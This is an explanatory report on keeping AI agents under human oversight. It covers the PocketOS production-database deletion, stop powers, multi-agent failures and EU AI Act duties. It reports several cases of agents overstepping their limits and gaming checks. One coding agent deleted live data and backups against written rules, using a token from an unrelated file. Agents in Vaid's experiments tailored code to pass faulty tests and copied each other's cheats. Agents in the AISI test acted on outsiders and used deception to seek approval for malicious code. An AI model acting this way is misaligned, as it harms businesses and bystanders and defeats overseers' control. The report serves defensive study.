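On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, was watching, but Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that he understood what had happened only when texts arrived saying that systems were going down.

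The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token (a stored key) from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

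On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already create narrower tokens, whereas Crane had said that every token had full power. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. The narrower tokens limited which projects someone could reach, so a token for the live project might still have been able to delete its data.

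Abdelwahab also says that Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane on Sunday. By then Crane had gone about two days without knowing that the data could be recovered, although he says he publicly alerted the chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion.

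Several limits could have prevented the deletion or contained it:

| Limit | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only test systems and test keys | It could not have touched the live database |
| The token can only change web addresses | Railway's system would have refused the command |
| A person must confirm deletions on a separate device | Crane could have refused, if he read the request carefully |
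| Deletions take effect after 48 hours | Crane could have reversed it on Friday |
| A recent backup sits in an account the token cannot reach | PocketOS would have lost only the data since that backup |

Crane's project had written rules against destructive commands, and the agent broke them. Crane concludes, as IMDA does, that something outside the agent has to enforce the limits. The delay and the separate backup are the most useful safeguards because they also protect against a careless employee or an intruder with a stolen key.

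Before the PocketOS case, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway had some warning of the danger from *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum in which a customer reports losing a volume this way on 13 April and an employee replies that the deletion is permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) the same 48-hour delay for commands sent by software.

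Delaying permanent deletion helps only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes an archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks for it until Monday, a 48-hour delay is too short. The manufacturer should make the delay longer than the longest gap between checks, and practise restoring a backup to find out how long it takes.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system can shift the harm to the people who depend on it, as when halted robotaxis blocked ambulances in San Francisco. FOW reports that during the 2010 crash, some trading firms protected themselves by withdrawing from the market, which left fewer buyers for everyone else. Others switched to manual trading but could cover only a few shares.

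Britain's flight planning system failed on 28 August 2023 because it mishandled one valid flight plan. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a place in North Dakota and another in France shared a three-letter code, which led the software to calculate a route that left British airspace before entering it. The software shut down to avoid sending false data to air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

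The shutdown protected safety, and the review found that it led to no safety incidents. But staff entering flight plans by hand could handle only about 60 an hour, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour, so NATS, the air traffic control company, had to restrict flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

A full manual replacement would have been hard to justify. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80% of the normal capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented the whole cost of such a failure, they would pay for themselves only if a failure happened at least every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to cause more errors. The review accepted that such a large expansion was not worthwhile, but called on NATS to look for smaller improvements.

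The system held flight data for the next four hours, so staff could keep traffic moving and reduce it in stages while engineers worked on the fault. At 11:00, about two and a half hours after the failure, staff limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. They lowered the limit to 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00, but exempted some priority flights. NATS says about 75% of the day's planned flights still operated.

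The delays in getting help were easier to avoid. An engineer on call at home took an hour and a half to reach the site. Staff took more than four hours to contact the manufacturer, which then found a solution in about 30 minutes. Until then, each attempt to reconnect sent the same flight plan back into the system and shut it down again. No single person was in charge of managing the incident, and NATS's own investigation recommended considering such a role.

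The food manufacturer's equivalent of stored data is the flour in its warehouse. With four days' stock, it can stop the software for a morning without closing a production line. If the software normally places 500 orders a day and three buyers can each place 60 by hand, the company should decide in advance which 180 orders matter most. The buyers also need regular practice and a supplier list they can open when the software is off.

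**Partial stops** leave the harmless work running. The manufacturer could block new suppliers and unusual prices while allowing small repeat orders, but only if it has built its software to distinguish between them. In June 2026, according to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages over the following weeks, after training a filter against the weakness that had concerned the government.

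Restarting needs the same care. The manufacturer should remove the cause of the fault, restart with a low spending cap, and compare the first orders with ones a buyer has worked out by hand. Perez examined 40 sets of laws and guidelines on AI and found that none fully explained when a stopped system may resume.

### Signs that a stop power exists only on paper

| Sign | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
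| A limit appears in a document, but nothing enforces it | Knight's $2 million account limit | Try to exceed it in a test |
| Staff may disconnect the system, but nobody has said when | Knight's technicians kept diagnosing | Give the person on duty a realistic alarm and see what they do |
| The screen reports a stop, but actions continue | The frameworks that Khan tested | Look for later actions in outside records |
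| The key expert is hard to reach | The NATS engineer at home on a bank holiday | Call them at night or on a holiday |
| The backup shares the main system's weakness | NATS's second system, and PocketOS's backups | Ask what single fault or command would disable both |
| Manual equipment exists, but staff cannot use it fully | A second NATS centre had terminals but nobody trained to enter full flight plans | Run the work by hand for an hour |
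| After an incident, the company fixes only the exact fault | Knight's narrow response to a $7.5 million error in 2011 | Ask which other systems could fail in a similar way |

A drill can test most of these at once. After the NATS failure, the reviewers recommended a forum where the aviation industry could rehearse major incidents together, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Aviation regulator publishes independent review*. The manufacturer can start by planting a fault in a test copy of the software on a quiet afternoon and timing how long passes between the first bad order and the last one sent.

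The company can then use the drill time to set the spending limit. If the drill takes 12 minutes and the company can afford to lose $60,000, the software should not be able to spend more than $5,000 a minute. If the company needs a higher limit, it has to find a faster way to stop the software.

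## Oversight when decisions cross organisations and industries

Even a food manufacturer that has practised stopping its own software can't stop a customer's. If a supermarket's purchasing agent sends a mistaken order, the manufacturer can refuse it, but it can't inspect the agent or find out which other companies have received the same mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, offers a framework for working out who can act when agents from different organisations deal with one another.

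### Three tiers and four practices

The framework has three tiers, which differ in how much governance the two sides of a dealing have in common.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A company's help-desk agents pass requests to one another | The company set up all the agents | The company |
| Federated governance: several organisations share a set of rules | Sellers' pricing agents compete on an online marketplace | The marketplace's terms bind every seller | Each seller for its own agent, and the marketplace for what passes between them |
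| Open environments: no one governs the whole | An agent uses a tool from a public directory that anyone can add to | The agent's owner verifies what it can and distrusts the rest | Each owner for its own agent. Anything wider needs voluntary cooperation |

Federated governance has two parts. An agreement sets out what each organisation must do, such as reporting incidents or taking part in tests. Common infrastructure, such as a register of agents or a fixed message format, enforces some of those duties automatically. In open environments, Gradient Institute advises organisations to treat any unknown agent as possibly hostile. Organisations can restrict their own agent to a narrow job, or try to build trust through voluntary standards that others also adopt.

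A company can move to a different tier without noticing. Suppose it builds a customer service agent for human customers, and a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund. The company's system now includes an agent it does not govern, and its earlier tests with people may no longer apply.

Four practices become harder at higher tiers. Attribution means establishing which agents, people and organisations caused an outcome. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent has a mandate from someone accountable for it. Oversight means monitoring and intervening. Evaluation means checking that the whole system is fit for its purpose, before and during use.

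| Practice | One organisation governs | Several share rules | No one governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Record every agent's actions in one place | Join up records that different companies hold | Nobody may be able to link an agent to its owner |
| Authorisation | Limit the authority that one agent can pass to another | Catch an unauthorised deal before the other side acts on it | Copies of an agent might keep running after its owner withdraws permission |
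| Oversight | Keep up with the number of actions | Notice patterns that no single company can see | Agents might develop ways of communicating that people cannot read |
| Evaluation | Test all the agents together | Test with agents whose design other companies keep private | An unknown agent may behave differently outside the test |

Better records help investigators attribute harm when part of the history is missing, or when the history is complete but nobody can find the step that mattered. Sometimes, though, the harm came from many reasonable actions and no single step was decisive, as when the bakery lost its credit because of the storm. An investigator can then attribute the outcome only to the whole group, however good the records are.

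Much of what the framework covers has not happened at scale. When Gradient Institute consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across their business, and most outside parties that agents dealt with were still human. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people negotiate on the suppliers' side. The framework is therefore a better guide to who could act than to how often each failure occurs or how well each remedy works.

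### A wrong forecast passes through four companies

Suppose a supermarket's sales data includes one busy Saturday twice. Customers still buy 10,000 cases of frozen pizza a week, but the supermarket's purchasing agent now forecasts sales of 12,000. The supermarket aims to keep two weeks' sales in stock, so the agent orders 16,000 cases, with 12,000 to sell and 4,000 to raise the stock from 20,000 to 24,000.

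The food manufacturer's agent sees orders rise from 10,000 to 16,000. It also aims for two weeks' stock, so it plans to make 28,000 cases. In general, if a company treats a change in demand as permanent, its own order changes by

(1 + weeks of stock it holds) × change in demand

If each company holds two weeks' stock, the error triples at each one. A mistake of 2,000 cases becomes 6,000 and then 18,000, even though both agents followed a sensible rule.

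The manufacturer's agent then uses a freight exchange, an online marketplace for haulage, to book 28 lorries for ingredients instead of its usual 10. Prices on that route rise for everyone. The ingredients for the extra 18,000 cases cost $360,000, so the agent asks the bank for a loan. The bank's agent checks the request against the supermarket's order and the freight bookings. Both seem to confirm that the manufacturer is growing, but both result from the events of the same Saturday.

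| Boundary | Who could see the error? | Who authorised the step? | Who can stop it? | Who must be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket to manufacturer | The supermarket, by comparing the forecast with its tills. The manufacturer sees only a large order | The supermarket's buying manager, by setting the agent's limit, and the manufacturer's sales manager, by setting the rules for accepting orders | Either company, until the manufacturer buys ingredients | The manufacturer's planners |
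| Manufacturer to freight exchange | Nobody at the exchange, which sees a surge in bookings but not the reason | The manufacturer's logistics manager | The manufacturer can cancel bookings, perhaps for a fee. The exchange can pause price rises | Hauliers who have set lorries aside, and other customers on the route |
| Manufacturer to bank | Nobody at the bank, unless someone asks where the evidence came from | The manufacturer's finance director, and the credit manager who set the bank's lending rules | The bank, until it pays out the loan | The bank's credit team |

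On Thursday, a planner at the supermarket finds the error and cancels the extra 6,000 cases. By then the manufacturer has bought ingredients for 18,000 cases that nobody needs, so correcting the original order no longer undoes its effects.

Although people authorised every step, nobody authorised the sequence as a whole. The supermarket may not know which bank the manufacturer uses, so it cannot warn the bank. The manufacturer is the only company that deals with the other three, and it has a reason to stay quiet because the bank might cut its credit. A contract should therefore require the manufacturer to send any correction to everyone who relied on the original order. The correction should also explain the cause, because a bank that sees only a cancelled order could conclude that the manufacturer is losing customers.

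The companies also need to agree on what their messages mean. Gradient Institute warns that two agents can give the same field, such as "deadline", different meanings. The supermarket might take "confirmed" to mean that the manufacturer has received the order, while the bank takes it to mean that the supermarket has to pay.

All three dealings fall in the federated tier, because a contract or the exchange's terms cover each one. But no rules cover all four companies, and the supermarket and the bank have no agreement with each other. The tiers describe a dealing between two agents well, but an organisation applying them to a longer chain should also ask which companies further along have no duty to warn it.

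### Failures that no single overseer can see

A second company's agent may miss the same mistake as the manufacturer's agent, because agents that run on the same or similar AI models tend to share errors. Gradient Institute cites a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, who tested more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company can vary the models it uses, but it cannot see which ones its customers and suppliers use unless their agreement requires them to say so.

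Using agents from different AI companies does not always stop an error from spreading. In mid-2025, such agents worked together in the AI Village, a public experiment in which each agent has its own computer and all of them share a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. The file had no record of its source, so nothing distinguished it from a genuine one.

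Errors can also grow through a market. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how this might happen when agents trade electricity:

1. A slightly favourable forecast for renewable energy reaches several trading agents at once. They treat it as a signal to buy, and the price edges up.
2. Other agents and human traders who follow trends see the rise and buy too.
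3. Industry news sites report the rising price, and agents that scan the news take the reports as another reason to buy.
4. The price moves further from the cost of generating electricity, until a power plant fails or traders start selling to take their profits.

Each trading firm's overseer would see an agent buying in a rising market, which looks normal. The grid operator would see the price but not why each agent was buying. Darius and colleagues think such instability, unlike a crash in share prices, could threaten the power supply itself.

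This scenario is hypothetical, and its trigger is odd, since a forecast of plentiful wind would normally lower the price of electricity. A forecast of scarcity would be a more natural trigger for the same loop. The loop is plausible because automated selling triggered more automated selling in the 2010 share crash. Agents that trade against trends would dampen the loop, so a market with varied strategies should be safer than one where most agents react alike.

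Companies sometimes benefit from a pattern that harms everyone else. Pricing agents can each learn that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, and so settle on high prices without communicating. Gradient Institute cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software, which did not use language models. An overseer at one station would have seen a program doing its job well. Only someone who could compare prices across the market would have had both much chance of noticing the pattern and a reason to object.

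### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

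Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When 68 agents worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 in a team setting without it.

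The effect of seeing someone else cheat was larger still:

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | The record showed only honest work | 4% |
| An audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | The acceptance still stood | 96% |
| An honest agent gave a warning after the system had accepted the cheat | 82% | The same warning, when the cheat had no label | 20% |
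| A new problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% | The same, after an empty record | 32% |
| A new problem for a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% | The same, after an empty record | 32% |

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Agents probably took the record as both permission to cheat and instructions for doing so, since it contained code that passed the test.

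Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Overall, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always last.

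These results come mostly from one OpenAI model, which accounted for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the tasks were unusual because an honest agent could never pass. All the agents worked within one system, so the experiments do not show how far cheating would spread between companies that share less of their work.

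Still, they suggest that companies should be careful about what agents can see in a shared record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance. Auditors need to see rejected work, but other agents usually don't, so a company could keep it in a log that only auditors can read. Nobody has yet tested whether that would stop the spread.

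### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against people and organisations that had no part in the test. AISI was measuring how well seven AI models could solve two cybersecurity challenges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used deception to seek approval for it.

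AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring alerted AISI's security team to unusual data leaving a test system, activity that had begun on 25 July. Staff began examining the agent's work within minutes and found the malicious code. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then checked all 122 runs for similar behaviour. Monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the problem earlier, but AISI had none.

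People outside the institute had to protect themselves. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project's code, rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which an outside user also publicly warns against accepting the change. None of these people had agreed to supervise AISI's agents. The project was safe because it had its own approval step for changes and the person responsible for that step was paying attention.

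AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI also promptly brought in the models' developers and government cybersecurity and AI bodies. AISI published its account a week after the alert.

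AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A more capable agent might have persuaded the maintainer. AISI is therefore adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and will require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. These safeguards are better than asking maintainers to be more careful, because most maintainers will never know a test is under way.

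The incident also connected runs that AISI had treated as separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and materials it had left behind. Reading each run's log separately would not have shown this, so the evaluators had to compare what different agents had done on the same public website.

Ten runs out of 122 is not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because the conditions were permissive and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI also can't yet say when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, though this matters less to the maintainer, who faced the same malicious code regardless.

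### Comparing the arrangements on offer

Organisations can prepare for such failures in several ways. In the forecast error, contracts link the companies, whereas the people affected by the AISI incident had no agreement with the agents' owner.

| Arrangement | In the forecast case | In the AISI incident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The bank can confirm whose agent placed the order | The project could ask who stood behind an account | A known agent can still be wrong |
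| Shared logs | The companies can trace the loan request to the sales data | Outsiders had no log to consult | They mostly explain a failure afterwards |
| Narrowed delegation | An order 60% above normal waits for a person | The agents could have reached only the sites they needed | It doesn't limit other companies' agents |
| Agreed stop rights | A warning from the supermarket pauses the lorries and the loan | AISI could stop its agents, but the maintainer could only refuse the code | A needless stop costs other companies money |
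| Incident sharing | Other users of the forecasting software check their data | Other evaluators check their own tests | Companies have reasons to hide failures |

Narrowed delegation is the best place to start because a company can do it alone. Each agent gets only the authority its task requires and passes on less than it has. The system also needs to check that authority when the agent acts. Gradient Institute gives the example of an agent with permission to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. The seller's agent has no way to detect that the deal exceeds the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

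A reliable identity links each running agent to an accountable person or organisation. Each copy of an agent needs its own identity, or a log will not show which one acted. If agents can't be linked to their owners, one owner can make many agents look independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. If a freight exchange relied on reviews from other agents, a dishonest haulier could create a hundred agents to praise its service.

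Technical standards for such identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues these identities to agents across the open internet. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, since nobody has a list of everyone who might check it. Identities that expire quickly reduce the problem, but they are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

Each company can sign the record of its own agents' actions in a shared log in a way that reveals later changes, though the signature does not prove that the record is true. In the forecast case, a label showing the source of each figure would have been even more useful. If the order and the freight bookings had both been labelled with the same forecast, the bank's agent could have counted them as one piece of evidence instead of two.

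Companies may not want to show one another their customers and prices, but they can often share more limited information. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The manufacturer could likewise give the bank a reference number for the forecast without revealing the supermarket's sales.

An agreement on stop rights should specify who can pause what, for how long and on what evidence. The supermarket might have the right to freeze its own order immediately and to ask the manufacturer to hold any purchases based on it. The manufacturer would have to answer within an hour. The freight exchange could also delay unusually large bookings for a day. But the planner did not find the error until Thursday, so a one-day delay on Monday's booking would have helped only if it had prompted someone to check.

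Gradient Institute recommends keeping the triggers for automatic stops on shared resources secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. US stock exchanges publish theirs, which helps traders prepare. A freight exchange could keep the exact threshold secret but tell members what a stop would block and how it would notify them. No automatic stop covers the open internet. If a fault spread across several platforms, each operator would have to act to stop it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for halting other people's business.

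Sharing incidents helps other organisations look for the same fault. Public databases mostly contain failures that were already public, so they miss those that companies find and fix internally. AISI's openness sets a good example. In an August update on its own security, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Such a scan takes much less work than dealing with a second incident.

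Incident reports need enough detail to distinguish one cause from another. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents from cybersecurity tests in 2026. The law firm Lowenstein warns that the three organisations' controls failed in different ways, so treating the cases as one would lead to the wrong fixes. If the supermarket reported only that "an agent ordered too much", another company might lower its spending limits and never check for duplicated sales data.

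Joint tests would show whether these arrangements work together. The four companies could run copies of their agents in a shared test environment, plant a false forecast, and see how far it spread and who warned whom. If the bank refused to take part, the others could build a stand-in for its agent, but the result would depend on their guesses about how the bank lends.

### How far the aviation comparison goes

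A flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine, even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses this example to show what shared rules can do. The rules in this case are set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The comparison suits a freight exchange fairly well, because the exchange knows its members, can require common message formats and can exclude a company that breaks the rules.

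Shared rules leave gaps even in aviation. Britain's flight planning system failed in 2023 because two places had the same three-letter code. Companies that agree on a common format for orders should expect similar ambiguities and test for them.

The comparison with aviation is much weaker on the open internet. Operators can copy an agent in seconds, which an airline cannot do with an aircraft. An unregistered agent can open an account on a public website and start work, while an unregistered airliner would struggle to get permission to land anywhere. No airline gains from a collision, but sellers can gain when their pricing agents stop competing, so they have less reason to report it.

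Aviation also has independent accident investigators. AI has had at least one similar inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Anyone investigating the pizza order would need records from four companies, and each could refuse unless a contract or the law required it to provide them.

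## What the law requires and who is liable

The AI Act, the EU's main law on human oversight, requires oversight only of "high-risk" AI systems. If the storm had closed a motorway in the EU, that requirement would have applied to at most one of the programs that reacted to it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. Or its intended use can appear on a list in Annex III of the act, which includes recruitment, education, policing and credit.

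| Program | Does the AI Act require human oversight? |
|---|---|
| The haulier's routing software | No, because the use is not on the list |
| The lorries' driving computers | Not directly, because the act leaves vehicles to vehicle safety law |
| The manufacturer's purchasing software | No |
| The trading firm's program | No, but EU financial rules require the firm to be able to cancel all its open orders at once |
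| The lender's program | Probably, if the bakery's owner trades as an individual. No, if the bakery is a company, because the list covers only the credit of natural persons |

A program that follows fixed rules may fall outside the act, because the act's definition covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

### When EU law requires an overseer

A high-risk system is still high-risk with a person in the loop. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". An employer that uses software to rank CVs still has to comply with the high-risk rules, even if its staff then read every CV.

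Under the draft guidelines, a provider could not avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding a use in its terms of service. If it advertises an agent for any office task, and choosing people to interview is a foreseeable use, the agent would be high-risk even if the terms exclude recruitment.

A deployer can also become a provider. In Data Protection Report's example, an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs takes on the provider's duties for design and testing, often without having built any of the underlying technology. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require the original provider to help by supplying technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. But that duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.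 An employer should therefore read the terms before it builds the agent, because it could take on all the provider's duties without any right to the information it needs.

Several agents working together may count as one system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. This approach should stop a provider from splitting a hiring process into small, harmless-looking agents. It is much less likely to cover a supermarket, a manufacturer and a bank whose separate agents happen to deal with one another.

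The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects the final version by the end of 2026. For systems outside the high-risk class, such as the purchasing software, the act still requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendments make clear that companies need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### What the provider must build

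Article 14 sets out what providers of high-risk systems must make possible. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs, which the 2026 amendments did not change.

Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Those risks do not include mistakes that only cost a company money. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

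Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The act does not specify how to prove each ability, so the right-hand column suggests evidence a deployer could ask for.

| Overseers must be able to | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known failures, and a screen that displays unusual behaviour |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The results of a test with seeded errors |
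| Interpret the output correctly | Overseers' own explanations of a sample of outputs |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A trial in which someone reverses a real type of decision |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A timed stop, checked against records outside the system |

The second ability is the weakest, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A provider could meet the literal wording of the paragraph with a training slide. In a European Commission experiment, a warning did not stop a biased AI from influencing HR and banking professionals.

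None of this requires a person to approve each decision. An overseer on the loop, with good information and a working stop button, can satisfy paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 is the exception. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, and requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

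AI agents may have trouble meeting these requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That seems right for the first ability, because an overseer cannot understand a system's limits if they keep changing. The paper says providers should start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is similar to the list of actions that Singapore's guide recommends, so a company that has made one has done much of the work for the other.

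### What the deployer must do and record

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must appoint overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements cover most of what Sterz and colleagues thought an overseer needs, but they don't include wanting to reduce risk. For example, the article would not stop a lender from paying its overseers by the number of loans they clear.

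| Duty | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | The version of the instructions in force on each date |
| Assign suitable overseers | Names, shifts, training and written powers |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | The source of the data and the checks on it |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if normal use may create a serious risk | Alarms, decisions and the times of both |
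| Report a serious incident to the provider first, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Copies of each report |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | The logs, and proof that someone can read them |
| Tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them | The notices |

Financial law already requires banks to keep records and supervise their systems. Under Article 26, a bank that follows those governance rules counts as having met its duty to monitor, and it can keep its logs with the same records.

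The duty to keep logs applies only to logs under the deployer's control. If the logs are on the provider's servers, the deployer should secure access by contract. The six-month minimum is also short compared with the three years that the EU's new product liability rules give an injured person to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs after seven months may have obeyed the AI Act but lost evidence it needs to defend itself. Privacy law limits how long the company can keep personal data, so it should decide in advance which records it needs and why.

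Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that score individuals' credit, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

### Dates, fines and missing standards

These duties do not apply yet. The act set August 2026 as the date for listed uses such as credit and recruitment, but the amending regulation moved it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

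The exemption for older systems could be large. A lender that installs a credit program in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never have to provide the oversight required of a rival that installs one a month later. How the exemption applies to agents is less clear, because their providers replace the underlying model every few months. A new model could change an agent's behaviour far more than a redesigned screen would, so a deployer should not assume that the exemption still applies after an upgrade.

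Breaching Article 26 or a provider's duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives the full scale). A lender with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The amendments extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. When setting a fine within these limits, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, and what the company did to limit the harm.

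One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Authorities presume that a provider meets the act's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the first standard, which covers how providers manage quality, took effect on 14 October 2026. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development that month.

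DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the oversight draft, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents lists promising clauses on how quickly overseers must react, overload, testing for automation bias, and what to do when people cannot technically intervene in real time. If the final version requires a real test of automation bias, it will go well beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it.

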